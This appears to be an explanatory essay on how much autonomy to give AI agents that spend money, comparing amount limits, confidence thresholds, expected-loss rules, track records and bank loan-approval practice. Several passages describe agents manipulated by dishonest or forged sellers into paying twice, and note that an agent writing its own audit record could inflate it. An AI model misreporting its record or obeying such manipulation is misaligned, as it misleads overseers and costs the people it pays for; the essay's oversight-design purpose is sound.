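A shop can instead set the agent's limits by its track record. If an audit finds 12 errors in 1,000 small refunds but 60 in 500 exchanges, the shop can let the agent make small refunds on its own but require it to escalate exchanges. European payment rules apply a similar idea to companies, letting those with lower fraud rates skip extra authentication on larger payments.

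*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) measured how well agents spend money. It gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each. In each task, the agent bought price data and company filings to answer a client's question within a budget of a few cents. The sellers were simulated, and some set traps. Software compared every payment with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's expense report.

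Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra failed only one task each, while GPT-6 Luna failed 44 of the 80. Across all models, 175 of 960 runs failed. Two simple mistakes were the main failure in most of these: paying twice for the same thing (55 runs) and paying more than the listed price (another 55). Agents paid in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought.

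One of these cases shows how a mistaken payment can fit within a budget. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had each bought a filing for $0.001 when the seller asked them to pay again. Sonnet paid, while Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for $0.010. Sonnet's run failed although it had spent only $0.013 of its $0.024 budget, while Opus spent $0.022 and passed. A tighter budget of $0.015 would have stopped Opus but still allowed Sonnet's second payment. Over the whole benchmark, Sonnet paid on all nine of the repeat requests it received, and Opus paid on none of those it received.

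The researchers recommend setting each model's spending authority by its measured performance and checking receipts and listed prices before each payment. The checks may matter more, because ordinary software could block most of these failures for any of the models. The evidence for setting authority by performance comes from a small test with one scored run per model per task, and even 79 passes out of 80 are compatible with a true success rate of 93%. Agents might also behave differently with thousands of dollars or with real sellers. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the service they used to access the models, so the company has a commercial interest in agents that pay.

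### A scheme for promotion and demotion

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system that could raise and lower an agent's permissions automatically. The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions and uses the score to place the agent in one of four tiers. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%.

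| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must stay at least five points above the next tier's minimum score for 50 consecutive actions. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a set minimum or the system detects a prompt injection. If people reject 30% of its proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70. The system also compares the agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy and penalises overconfident failures at double the normal rate. Software outside the agent enforces the tier's limits.

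AWS sells the components and reports no results for the scheme. If accuracy is the percentage of correct actions, an agent that got 7 of its last 50 wrong but was perfect on every other measure would score 96.5, enough for the top tier. Most companies would not give full access to an agent that is wrong 14% of the time. Fifty actions are also too few to detect rarer errors reliably, since an agent that is wrong 2% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through 50 without a mistake.

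Similar proposals have little more evidence behind them. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tests a six-level scheme only in simulation, with weights and thresholds that its designers chose but did not calibrate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends automatically cancelling an agent's permissions when its reputation score suddenly drops. That limits further damage once a failure has lowered the score, but it doesn't prevent the first bad payment.

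### Self-report and record under attack

The main advantage of a track record over self-reported confidence is that a forged invoice can lead the agent to report 99% certainty but can't change the result of last month's audit. This holds only if the agent doesn't write the record. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that test results, error rates and histories often come from the same session that stands to gain more authority. If a shop's agent marks its own refunds as correct, it can inflate its record as easily as its confidence, though more slowly. The shop needs to get the outcomes from another source, such as customer complaints, bank reversals or a person who checks a random sample.

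Zhang and Zhang write that an agent's record can become out of date when the agent gets a new model or tool, or when it saves instructions from something it read. A record can also become out of date when only the task changes. A programming agent that has tested code reliably for months may then be allowed to release it, with the same model and tools but much greater consequences.

Hostile cases are the hardest for a track record to cover, because an attacker can look for whatever the record left out. In the Agent Money Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks about staying within a budget but only 7 of the 26 with dishonest sellers. A shop that had audited only the budget tasks would have seen a perfect record. Zhang and Zhang would therefore let good performance raise an agent's permissions only up to a ceiling that the user sets in advance and that later success cannot raise.

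## Combining the two by comparing expected loss with the cost of review

An amount limit uses only the size of the possible loss, and a confidence threshold uses only the chance of a mistake. A shop can use both by checking whether a review of each action would be worth its price. Let p be the probability that the action is right, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of a review, and assume for now that the reviewer catches every error. If the agent acts alone, the shop loses (1 − p) × L on average. If the agent escalates, the shop pays c. The agent should therefore act alone only when

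(1 − p) × L ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c/L.

The second form gives the confidence the agent needs, which rises with the stakes. If a review costs $10, the agent needs to be 80% sure to risk $50, 99% sure to risk $1,000 and 99.99% sure to risk $100,000. If the most it can lose is under $10, it can act no matter how unsure it is, because even a mistake it was certain to make would cost less than the review.

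### Where the rule comes from

Cost-sensitive abstention is the theory of when to decline a decision, given the costs of errors and of declining. C. K. Chow worked out its central rule in 1957 and 1970 papers on machines that read printed characters, such as the numbers on bank cheques. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. A machine that was unsure of a character could reject it and leave it for a person to inspect. Chow gave every outcome a cost, possibly in dollars, and had the machine choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. The 1957 paper allowed some errors to cost more than others, since reading a 4 as an asterisk might do less harm than reading it as a 9.

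The 1970 paper covers the simpler case in which all errors cost the same. The machine should accept its best guess when the probability that it is right is at least

1 − (W<sub>r</sub> − W<sub>c</sub>) / (W<sub>e</sub> − W<sub>c</sub>),

where W<sub>e</sub>, W<sub>r</sub> and W<sub>c</sub> are the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading. If a correct action costs nothing, a rejection costs $10 and an error costs $1,000, the cut-off is 99%, the same as above.

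Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different cut-offs, without anyone identifying the errors. A shop could similarly estimate how many mistakes its agent makes by adding up the agent's stated chances of error. This would be convenient for $40 refunds that nobody wants to audit, but it works only if the stated chances are accurate. If the agent states 99.9% confidence for every action, the sum will come to one mistake per thousand actions, however many it actually makes.

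Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment of x dollars, where the costs depend on the size of the payment. Approving a genuine payment earns the bank 2% of x, and approving a fraudulent one loses x. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. The bank should approve when the probability that the payment is genuine is at least (x + 20)/(1.02x + 40). This threshold is 85% for a $100 payment and 96% for a $1,000 payment, but it never rises above about 98%.

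The required probability levels off because refusing a larger payment also gives up a larger profit. If a review costs a flat $10, the required confidence keeps rising towards 100% as payments get larger. The shop therefore needs to include the cost of delay in c. If holding a $5,000 invoice for review also incurs a $90 late fee, the review costs $100 in total, and the agent needs only 98% confidence to pay without review, instead of 99.8%.

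Elkan recommends training a classifier in the ordinary way and then applying the costs to its probabilities. The shop can therefore run the permission rule in separate software and update the cost of review without training a new model. The documentation for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, includes a worked example of this kind for card fraud.

### What the simpler rules assume

An amount limit is a special case of the expected-loss rule. If the agent is equally reliable on every action, p is constant and the rule becomes L ≤ c/(1 − p). With an agent that is right 98% of the time and a $10 review, the limit is $500. A confidence threshold is the special case in which every action has the same stakes. If each mistake costs $500 and a review still costs $10, the threshold is 1 − 10/500, or 98%. A $500 limit and a 98% threshold therefore suit the same typical action, but the limit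 can allow an unusually risky action without review, and the threshold can allow an unusually large one.

The probability p can come from a track record instead of the agent's self-reported confidence. In the earlier audit example, the error rates were 1.2% for small refunds and 12% for exchanges. Dividing $10 by these rates gives a limit of $833 for refunds and $83 for exchanges. But the audit covered only refunds under $50, so the $833 limit assumes that the agent does no worse on larger ones.

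An exam can encourage the same behaviour through its marking scheme. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then gains points on average only if the candidate's probability of being right is above t. At t = 80% a wrong answer loses 4 points, and at t = 99% it loses 99. In the shop, one point corresponds to the $10 that the agent saves by acting correctly without a review. A wrong $1,000 action costs $990 more than a review would have, which is equivalent to losing 99 points. A test with a single penalty therefore checks whether an agent abstains sensibly at only one level of stakes. An agent that does well with a 4-point penalty may still be too willing to risk $1,000.

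### Five actions under four rules

The table compares four rules on five actions. It assumes that a review costs $10 and catches every error. The fourth rule escalates every action above $500 and uses the expected-loss rule to decide which smaller actions to escalate as well.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Chance of being right | $500 amount limit | 98% confidence threshold | Expected-loss rule | $500 limit with added escalations |
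|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, muddled claim | $40 | 85% | Alone, $6 | Review, $10 | Alone, $6 | Alone, $6 |
| Refund, new account | $400 | 90% | Alone, $40 | Review, $10 | Review, $10 | Review, $10 |
| Refund, regular customer | $400 | 99.5% | Alone, $2 | Alone, $2 | Alone, $2 | Alone, $2 |
| Invoice, known supplier | $5,000 | 99.9% | Review, $10 | Alone, $5 | Alone, $5 | Review, $10 |
| Invoice, new supplier | $5,000 | 98% | Review, $10 | Alone, $100 | Review, $10 | Review, $10 |
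| **Total expected cost** | | | **$68** | **$127** | **$33** | **$38** |
| **Total if the model states 99.9% for everything** | | | **$68** | **$153** | **$153** | **$68** |

With accurate probabilities, no rule can have an expected cost below $33, because the expected-loss rule picks the cheaper option for every action. The amount limit costs $35 more: $30 from letting the agent pay the doubtful $400 refund and $5 from reviewing an invoice that was almost certainly fine. The confidence threshold costs $94 more, of which $90 comes from the new supplier's invoice. A 2% chance of error means an expected loss of $8 on a $400 refund but $100 on a $5,000 invoice.

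The example makes the simpler rules look somewhat worse than they would with better-chosen thresholds. Reviewing all five actions would cost $50, so the $500 limit is worse than no automation. A $100 limit would cost $46. The new supplier's invoice is exactly at the 98% confidence threshold, and raising that threshold to 99.5% would cut the total to $37. A well-chosen confidence threshold can therefore come close to the expected-loss rule, at least for this set of actions.

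The last row of the table shows what happens if the model's stated confidence is 99.9% for every case while its real chances of being right stay the same. The expected-loss rule then gives an expected loss of $5 on each $5,000 invoice, so the agent pays both. It also pays the doubtful refund, and the total rises to $153, the same as with no rule. The confidence threshold fails in the same way. The amount limit doesn't use stated confidence, so its total stays at $68. The fourth rule no longer escalates anything below $500, so it becomes a plain amount limit.

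Compared with the expected-loss rule, the fourth rule costs $5 more if the confidence figures are accurate and $85 less if they are worthless. It is the better choice here if the shop thinks the chance that they are worthless is more than about 6%. Measurements have shown that language models can be overconfident, so that chance is hard to dismiss. If the agent is too cautious, the fourth rule adds unnecessary reviews, but these cost at most $10 each.

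### When the reviewer misses errors

If the reviewer misses a share m of the agent's errors, an escalated action costs c + m × (1 − p) × L on average. The agent should then act alone when

(1 − p) × L ≤ c/(1 − m).

For deciding when to review, a $10 reviewer who misses half the errors is equivalent to a perfect reviewer who charges $20. The agent then needs to be only 98% sure to risk $1,000, instead of 99%. The threshold falls because a review that catches fewer errors is worth less, even though a careless reviewer makes the shop less safe. In the five-action example, the expected-loss rule would still send the same two actions to review, but the total expected cost would rise from $33 to $103. Evidence is needed to tell whether real reviewers miss more or less than half.

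Reviewers can also block correct actions. If a reviewer refuses 5% of valid refunds and each of those refusals costs the shop $100 in lost business, this adds at most $5 to the average cost of a review.

### When there are more cases than reviewers can handle

The shop may have a fixed number of reviewers instead of a price per review. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this as the case where the bottleneck is how quickly somebody can process the rejected cases, and credits Chow's 1957 paper with the first solution. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare three ways to state the problem:

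- In the cost-based model, each rejection has a price, and the aim is to minimise the total cost.
- In the bounded-abstention model, the system must handle at least a set share of cases alone, and the aim is to minimise the average loss on those cases.
- In the bounded-improvement model, the average loss on cases the system handles alone must stay below a target, and the aim is to handle as many as possible.

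Franc and colleagues prove that all three models have the same kind of solution. The system ranks cases by expected loss, accepts those below a cut-off and rejects those above it. Only the method of finding the cut-off differs. The second and third models are useful when the shop can't easily put errors and reviews in the same units, for instance when it measures reviews in staff hours and errors in lost customers.

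In the five-action example, the expected losses are $100, $40, $6, $5 and $2. If the shop can review two actions, it should review the first two, as it would if each review cost $10. If it can review only one, it should pick the new supplier's invoice, as it would if a review cost anything from $40 to just under $100. *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) points out that, under mild assumptions, every limit on the share of rejections corresponds to some price per rejection. A shop whose reviewers are fully booked therefore has a higher effective cost of review than their wages suggest.

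Sometimes the best rule chooses at random which actions the agent handles alone. Suppose the five actions represent equally common types, and the shop wants an average loss of at most $4 on those the agent handles alone. The agent can handle the $2 and $5 types, which average $3.50. Adding all of the $6 type would raise the average to $4.33, so the best rule lets the agent handle a randomly chosen half of the $6 actions.

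This ranking assumes that every review takes the same time. If the invoice takes 30 minutes to check and the doubtful refund takes 3, reviewing the invoice prevents about $3 of expected loss per minute, compared with about $13 for the refund. A busy reviewer should start with such refunds.

Minimising the total cost can also leave a high error rate on rare cases. Narasimhan and colleagues tested Chow's rule on a set of images in which some categories had 20 or fewer training examples. The error rate on accepted images was much higher for these categories than for common ones. A shop could have a low average loss while its agent keeps mishandling an unusual kind of request, so it should also check the error rate for each type of request.

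### Why confidence is hardest to verify where it matters most

Before the shop lets an agent risk $1,000 without review, it needs evidence that the agent is wrong at most 1% of the time on such actions. Suppose the shop checks n actions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were e, the chance of finding none would be (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, so the shop can say with 95% statistical confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. The expected-loss rule allows an error rate of c/L, so the shop needs to check about 3L/c actions in a row without finding an error.

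| Loss if wrong | Confidence needed | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 80% | 15 |
| $1,000 | 99% | 300 |
| $5,000 | 99.8% | 1,500 |
| $100,000 | 99.99% | 30,000 |

Larger actions need more trials but usually happen less often. A shop that pays three $5,000 invoices a month would need about 42 years to collect 1,500 trials. Errors add to the number needed. One error in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the shop would need about 474 trials in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

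A less cautious shop could use its best estimate of the error rate instead of an upper bound. If it first treated every error rate as equally likely, its estimate after n flawless trials would be 1/(n + 2). It would then need 98 trials for $1,000 actions and 9,998 for $100,000 actions. That is about a third as many trials as the upper bound requires, but the number still grows in proportion to the stakes.

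The shop could also count smaller payments as evidence about larger ones. This is reasonable if the agent does the same work for both, such as matching an invoice to an order. It is risky if fraudsters put more effort into forging large invoices, because the agent's record on small invoices would then make it look more reliable on large ones than it is.

Checking a self-reported confidence figure takes as many trials as checking a track record. To find out whether "99.99%" means one error in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 actions on which the agent stated that figure. It can collect some of this evidence from reviews it would carry out anyway, by recording the agent's proposed action and stated confidence before each one.

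A single confidence threshold needs less evidence than the expected-loss rule, because the shop only has to know whether each action's chance of being right is above or below the threshold. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) note in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that if rejecting costs a fifth as much as an error, a classifier that is more than 80% likely to be right should answer, and it doesn't matter whether the figure is 88% or 96%. Under the expected-loss rule, the threshold changes with the amount at stake, so the stated probabilities have to be accurate over a wide range, including the extreme values that are hardest to check.

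*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The shop could likewise set separate thresholds for refunds, exchanges and invoices, and adjust each one using past outcomes.

### Letting confidence only add reviews

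The verification problem suggests a way to set the amount limit in the fourth rule. After n flawless audited actions, the error rate is probably below 3/n, so the expected loss stays below the cost of review, c, for any L up to c × n/3. If a review costs $10, the limit is $120 after 36 flawless actions and $1,000 after 300. If the audit finds errors, the shop can replace 3/n with the upper bound on the error rate for that result. For 12 errors in 1,000 actions, that bound is about 1.9%, so the limit is roughly $515.

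Below this limit, the agent's stated confidence can trigger a review but can't prevent one. The track record determines how much the agent may risk, and the stated confidence identifies unusual cases. A fraudster who persuades the agent to report 99.9% confidence can remove an added review but can't raise the limit. Zhang and Zhang's user-set ceiling similarly restricts the track record's effect.

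A ceiling is also useful because expected loss doesn't account for how much harm a large loss would do. Under the expected-loss rule, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $10. A large company can accept that, but a small shop might not survive losing $100,000. Many mistakes can also happen at once, for example if a software update makes the agent misread every invoice from one supplier, so the shop still needs a cumulative limit.

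The disadvantage is that an agent can be very reliable on large payments and still have to escalate all of them. In the five-action example this costs only $5. It would cost much more in a business that makes thousands of large, routine payments, but such a business would also collect the evidence for a higher limit much sooner.

### What conformal risk control adds

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a confidence threshold with a guarantee about the average loss. It doesn't require calibrated confidence scores. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies it to language models as follows:

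1. Run the model on a set of cases with known answers, and record a confidence score and a loss between 0 and 1 for each.
2. Start with the strictest threshold. Take the cases that score above it, calculate their average loss and add a margin for chance.
3. If the result is within the target, move to the next lower threshold and repeat.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

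With Kotte's settings, there is at most a 10% chance that this procedure will approve a threshold whose true average loss exceeds the target. If no threshold passes, the shop has to review everything or accept a higher target.

The guarantee requires a lot of data when the target is strict. With the simplest margin, the shop would need about 15,000 flawless cases to certify an error rate of 1%. A margin that accounts for how little the losses vary reduces this to about 700. Measuring loss in dollars increases the number of cases needed. If the largest possible loss is $5,000 and the target is an average of $5 per action, the second margin requires about 7,000 flawless cases.

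Kotte also gives a quick test of whether a target is realistic. If the model's overall error rate is μ and the target is a lower rate α, the model must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases, even with a perfect confidence score. An agent that is wrong on 5% of refunds would have to escalate at least 4% of them to reach a 1% error rate. A real score also flags some correct refunds, so the actual share would be higher. In Kotte's tests of six open models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, the method certified 51 to 80 of 716 configurations at strict targets, depending on the margin. Many of the others had error rates far above the target.

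The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases, but fraudsters have a strong incentive to violate that assumption. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate exceeded the target, the average loss exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A monitor that received the correct answer for every case avoided these failures by certifying none of the 16 transfers, but few shops learn the true outcome of every refund.

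The guarantee also applies only to the average loss per action. An agent that handles thousands of $40 refunds well could take unreasonable risks on a few $5,000 invoices and still meet a target of $5 per action. The shop can reduce this problem by certifying each size of payment separately, but then it has fewer cases for each size, and the largest payments again have the fewest.

### Doubt that a reviewer could resolve

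So far, a 10% chance of error has had the same effect whatever its cause. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) separates two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the cases themselves, so more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. The paper's system abstains only because of epistemic uncertainty.

To measure it, Franc and Paplham use regret, the expected loss of the trained predictor minus that of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. The total expected loss on a case is T = A + E, where A is the loss that even the ideal predictor would suffer and E is the regret. With a predictor learned from limited data, Chow's rule abstains when T exceeds the cost of rejection. Franc and Paplham's rule abstains when E exceeds that cost, and they prove that this minimises expected regret when each rejection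 has a fixed cost.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a $400 refund for a missing parcel is valid, so the expected loss, T, is $40. If one in ten such claims is false and nothing in the record distinguishes them, an ideal predictor would also lose $40 on average. The regret, which is the difference between the two losses, is zero, and the agent should pay. If the agent has rarely seen this type of claim and an ideal predictor would lose only $4, the regret is $36. That exceeds the $10 cost of review, so the agent should escalate.

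This addresses a weakness in the expected-loss rule, which can send the reviewer cases that nobody could decide better. But the ideal predictor has only the agent's information, whereas a reviewer might phone the courier and find out where the parcel went, so a case with zero regret can still be worth reviewing. The shop would do better to estimate how much review usually improves decisions in that type of case.

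The method also relies on a Bayesian model, which assigns a probability to each of an assumed range of possible worlds before any data are collected. If that range leaves out the truth, the regret figure can be wrong. Franc and Paplham's worked example fits a straight line to ten data points. The true relationship is a straight line, and the model is given the correct noise level. A shop knows much less about how its agent fails, especially when a fraudster is trying to cause the failure.

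### Proposals for agents

A shop can apply the expected-loss rule with a few confidence bands instead of a separate calculation for each action. If a review costs $10, the agent could act alone up to $50 when it is at least 80% sure, up to $200 when it is at least 95% sure, and up to $1,000 when it is at least 99% sure. It would escalate anything larger. Each band uses the confidence needed at its upper end, so the agent escalates a little more often than the rule requires. For example, a $60 refund at 90% confidence has an expected loss of only $6 but would still go to review. The shop could also let the agent use each band only after enough audited actions without an error: 15 for the first, 60 for the second and 300 for the third.

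Published proposals for agents combine stakes and reliability more loosely. In AWS's tiers, for example, a person approves high-risk actions at the second level. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that agents that pay each other need "bounded autonomy", with a mandate that limits what each agent may do and a way to escalate to a person. Gong aims to expand the range of actions people can safely delegate, and the test is whether the savings from automation exceed the added costs of checking and accountability. This reasoning is close to that behind the expected-loss rule, but it gives no formula for individual payments.

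*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) comes closer to treating autonomy as a budget. It proposes a "control plane" for programming agents, a layer of software that would set how much freedom and how much review each task gets. It would base this on the task's risk, evidence of the agent's reliability, the money available and the time people have for review. A risky change to a program might need independent tests, a security check and approval from the code's owner, while a correction to the documentation might need very little. Bhati offers these ideas for others to test and reports no results.

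Bhati's evidence on programming also suggests that the cost of review will change as agents do more work. In a study of more than 100,000 developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, autonomous agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the gap to review, testing and other later stages that did not speed up as much. If the same happened in the shop, a growing queue would raise the effective cost of each review, and the agent would take larger risks alone under the expected-loss rule. The shop would have to hire more reviewers or keep a fixed ceiling to prevent this.

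## How banks set credit approval authority

Banks face much the same decision about their loan officers as the shop does about its agent. An officer who lends $250,000 to a failing restaurant may lose the bank most of that money, but having a second person check every $25,000 loan would be slow and expensive. Banks therefore give each officer an approval authority, the size and kind of loan the officer may approve without a more senior person's signature.

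Suppose a bakery wants to borrow $250,000, but its loan officer can only approve loans of up to $100,000. The officer collects the bakery's accounts, works out whether it can afford the repayments and writes a proposal. A senior loan officer who can approve up to $500,000 reads the proposal and approves it, refuses it or asks for changes. A larger loan would go to an executive or a credit committee, and the largest might go to the board of directors. These amounts are invented, and banks arrange the levels differently. Some require a signature at every level on the way up, while others send a large loan straight to someone who can approve it. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, says in its guidelines *General credit risk management* (2026) that banks typically combine individual authority, joint authority and committees, depending on the size and nature of the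 loan.

### What American banks do

The *Small Business Lending Survey* shows how common each arrangement is. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, published it in 2024 using data from 2022. The survey defines signature authority as the ability to authorise a loan of a certain size without review at a higher level. The table shows the share of banks where the first person to decide on a loan has this authority, and the share where it starts only at the third level or above. Large banks are those with at least $10 billion in assets.

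| Size of loan | First level, small banks | First level, large banks | Third level or above, small banks | Third level or above, large banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 89% | 85% | 2% | 1% |
| $250,000 | 43% | 58% | 13% | 1% |
| $1 million | 12% | 32% | 47% | 12% |
| $3 million | 5% | 29% | 70% | 32% |

Small and large banks treat a $25,000 loan almost identically but differ sharply at $1 million. The FDIC points out that $1 million is a bigger share of a small bank's assets. It is 0.2% of assets at a $500 million bank and 0.002% at a $50 billion bank. A ceiling based on what the bank can afford to lose would explain the difference. The expected-loss rule wouldn't explain it by itself, since a loan with a given chance of default has the same expected loss at both banks. A board member or the whole board also approves some small business loans at 62% of small banks, compared with 9%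 of large banks.

The FDIC also asked banks what changes the number of approvals a loan needs. The most common answer was the size of the loan or of the bank's total exposure to the borrower, which raises the number at 80% of banks. A weak debt service coverage ratio raises it at 67%. This ratio is the income a business has available for loan payments divided by those payments, so a bakery with $120,000 a year available for payments of $100,000 has a ratio of 1.2. Many banks also add approvals when they have less of a track record to judge by, even though the borrower may be sound. A borrower outside the bank's usual area has this effect at 57% of banks, and an industry the bank has little experience lending to has it at 53%.

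A borrower's good history has much less effect on the number of approvals. Only 26% of banks require fewer approvals for a borrower who has repaid earlier loans well, and 21% do so for a good deposit customer. At most of the others, good history makes no difference to the number. But a past loan relationship speeds up approval at nearly three-quarters of banks, so a good record more often speeds up a review than removes a reviewer. The shop could do something similar by attaching a supplier's last ten invoices to each escalated payment. That would make reviews quicker without letting the agent pay larger sums alone.

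### Adjusting authority for the borrower and the approver

Supervisors expect a bank to consider more than the loan amount when it delegates approval authority. The Basel Committee wants each person's authority to match their expertise, and wants boards and senior managers to receive enough information to judge how well approvers perform. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020), in force in the European Union, tell banks to consider the size and complexity of the loan, the borrower's risk profile, and the employee's training, expertise and seniority (passage reproduced in *Credit Decision Making*, from the online reference work Open Risk Manual).

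The same passage requires European banks to specify the powers and limits of automated models as well as those of people. When it finalised the guidelines, the EBA also clarified that banks may use automatic models such as scorecards for small loans, subject to conditions. A scorecard adds up points for facts such as income and repayment history, so it is much simpler than an agent.

Saudi Arabia's central bank, SAMA, is more explicit about combining amount and risk. Its *Delegation of Authority* (2013) requires a person's lending authority to reflect their level, experience, ability and character, and suggests that banks tie it to the borrower's risk rating. Banks must also review these authorities periodically and have a system for detecting misuse.

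A rating can safely raise someone's authority only if that person doesn't control the rating. The Basel Committee therefore says that a function independent of the one that originated the loan should set or confirm the rating. It also warns of conflicts of interest among staff whose pay depends on how much they lend. An officer who wants to make a loan has a reason to see the borrower favourably, even without intending to deceive. The officer's opinion can still influence the decision, especially at small banks. According to the FDIC, someone who decides on the loan meets the applicant at 89% of these banks. But a bank that follows the Basel guidance won't let an officer gain authority just by giving the borrower a better rating.

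Standard Chartered, a large international bank, gives corporate clients a credit grade from 1 to 14, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Grades 1 to 12 reflect the probability that a client will default, with 1 the safest, and clients in grades 13 and 14 have already defaulted or stopped performing. A separate team validates the rating models before the bank approves them, and the bank reviews a model again if its measured performance falls too far. A committee approves each proposal to underwrite a new loan or issue of securities, which means committing the bank to the deal before other investors have committed. Additional risk triggers depend on the type of exposure and the client's credit grade. Another independent team reviews and challenges the basis of credit approvals afterwards.

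### A small grid of amount and risk

A bank can combine amount and risk in a grid. In a made-up example, a bank loses 40% of a loan when the borrower defaults, so the expected loss is 0.4 times the amount times the probability of default. A loan officer may approve loans with an expected loss of up to $1,000, and a senior officer up to $5,000. Loans with a higher expected loss go to a committee. A loan officer may never approve more than $500,000 alone, even if the expected loss is within the limit.

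| Chance of default | $25,000 loan | $250,000 loan | $1 million loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Officer ($10) | Officer ($100) | Senior officer ($400) |
| 0.5% | Officer ($50) | Officer ($500) | Senior officer ($2,000) |
| 2% | Officer ($200) | Senior officer ($2,000) | Committee ($8,000) |
| 8% | Officer ($800) | Committee ($8,000) | Committee ($32,000) |

The figures in brackets are expected losses. The ceiling changes only the cell for the $1 million loan to the safest borrower, which the loan officer could otherwise approve because its expected loss is $400.

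The grid also shows why the rating has to be independent of the officers. If they could regrade a borrower from 8% to 0.5%, they could approve a $250,000 loan that should have gone to a committee. They still couldn't approve the $1 million loan, because it is above their ceiling at any rating.

A default is different from a mistake, however. If a bank makes 50 sound loans that each have a 2% chance of default, it should expect one to fail, and it charges interest partly to cover that. The risk grade describes the borrower, not the officer's judgement. In the shop, the closest equivalent is a fact about the customer or supplier that doesn't come from the agent, such as the age of the account or whether the supplier recently changed its bank details. A shop could build its own grid from such facts and leave out the agent's self-reported confidence.

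### What an Argentine bank did with better information

If a bank sets authority by risk, better evidence about its borrowers should change who approves their loans. Liberti, Seru and Vig (2021), in *Information, Credit, and Organization*, examined a case in which this happened. Lenders in Argentina reported borrowers' debts, collateral and credit ratings to a public register every month. Until July 1998, lenders could see entries only for borrowers who owed more than $200,000 in total or had a poor rating. The authorities then extended access to almost all borrowers, because CD-ROMs had made the data cheap to distribute.

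The researchers had internal records from a large multinational bank in the country. The bank's formula for the number of approvals required depended mainly on how much total credit was available to the borrower, how its finances were rated and whether it had fallen behind on payments. The approval levels were, in order, a loan officer, the division manager and the head of corporate lending. The researchers followed 2,227 corporate borrowers for 15 quarters. About 1,300 of them first appeared in the shared data in 1998.

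For the newly visible borrowers, the average approval level fell from 2.12 to 1.19, so at least four in five now needed only the loan officer's approval. For borrowers who had been visible all along, it fell from 2.22 to 2.04, which could be due to chance. The bank also lent the newly visible borrowers more money, which should have required more approvals under its old formula.

The bank delegated more only when the new evidence was favourable. If other banks rated a borrower at least as well as this bank did, the loan was approved at a lower level. About 9% of the newly visible borrowers had worse ratings elsewhere, and their loans were approved at a slightly higher level. Liberti and colleagues also looked at 16 borrowers who owed this bank $180,000 to $200,000 and so could have owed little to anyone else. The register contained almost nothing new about them, and the number of approvals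 on their loans didn't change. The group is small, but the result is consistent with the new information having caused the shift in approval levels.

Delegation increased mainly for borrowers with secured loans, where the bank can sell an asset if the borrower doesn't repay. The register could show whether a borrower had pledged collateral to other lenders, so the bank could better estimate both the likelihood and the size of a loss.

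The default rate stayed the same after the bank delegated more authority, while its return on lending to the newly visible borrowers rose by about 2.4 percentage points. This suggests that a bank can remove approvals without losing more money. However, the bank also had better information for choosing borrowers when it gave officers more authority, and better choices of borrowers could have concealed some worse decisions. The data also end in December 2000, a year before Argentina's financial system collapsed, so they don't show how the loans performed in the crisis.

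### European payment limits tied to measured fraud

European Union Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 links a money limit to a track record by formula. Online payments normally require strong customer authentication, meaning customers must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. A payment provider may skip this step for payments up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on how low its fraud rate is.

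| Largest payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Fraud on a payment at the limit, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers | Fraud on a payment at the limit, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 | 0.015% | €0.015 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 | 0.01% | €0.025 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 | 0.005% | €0.025 |

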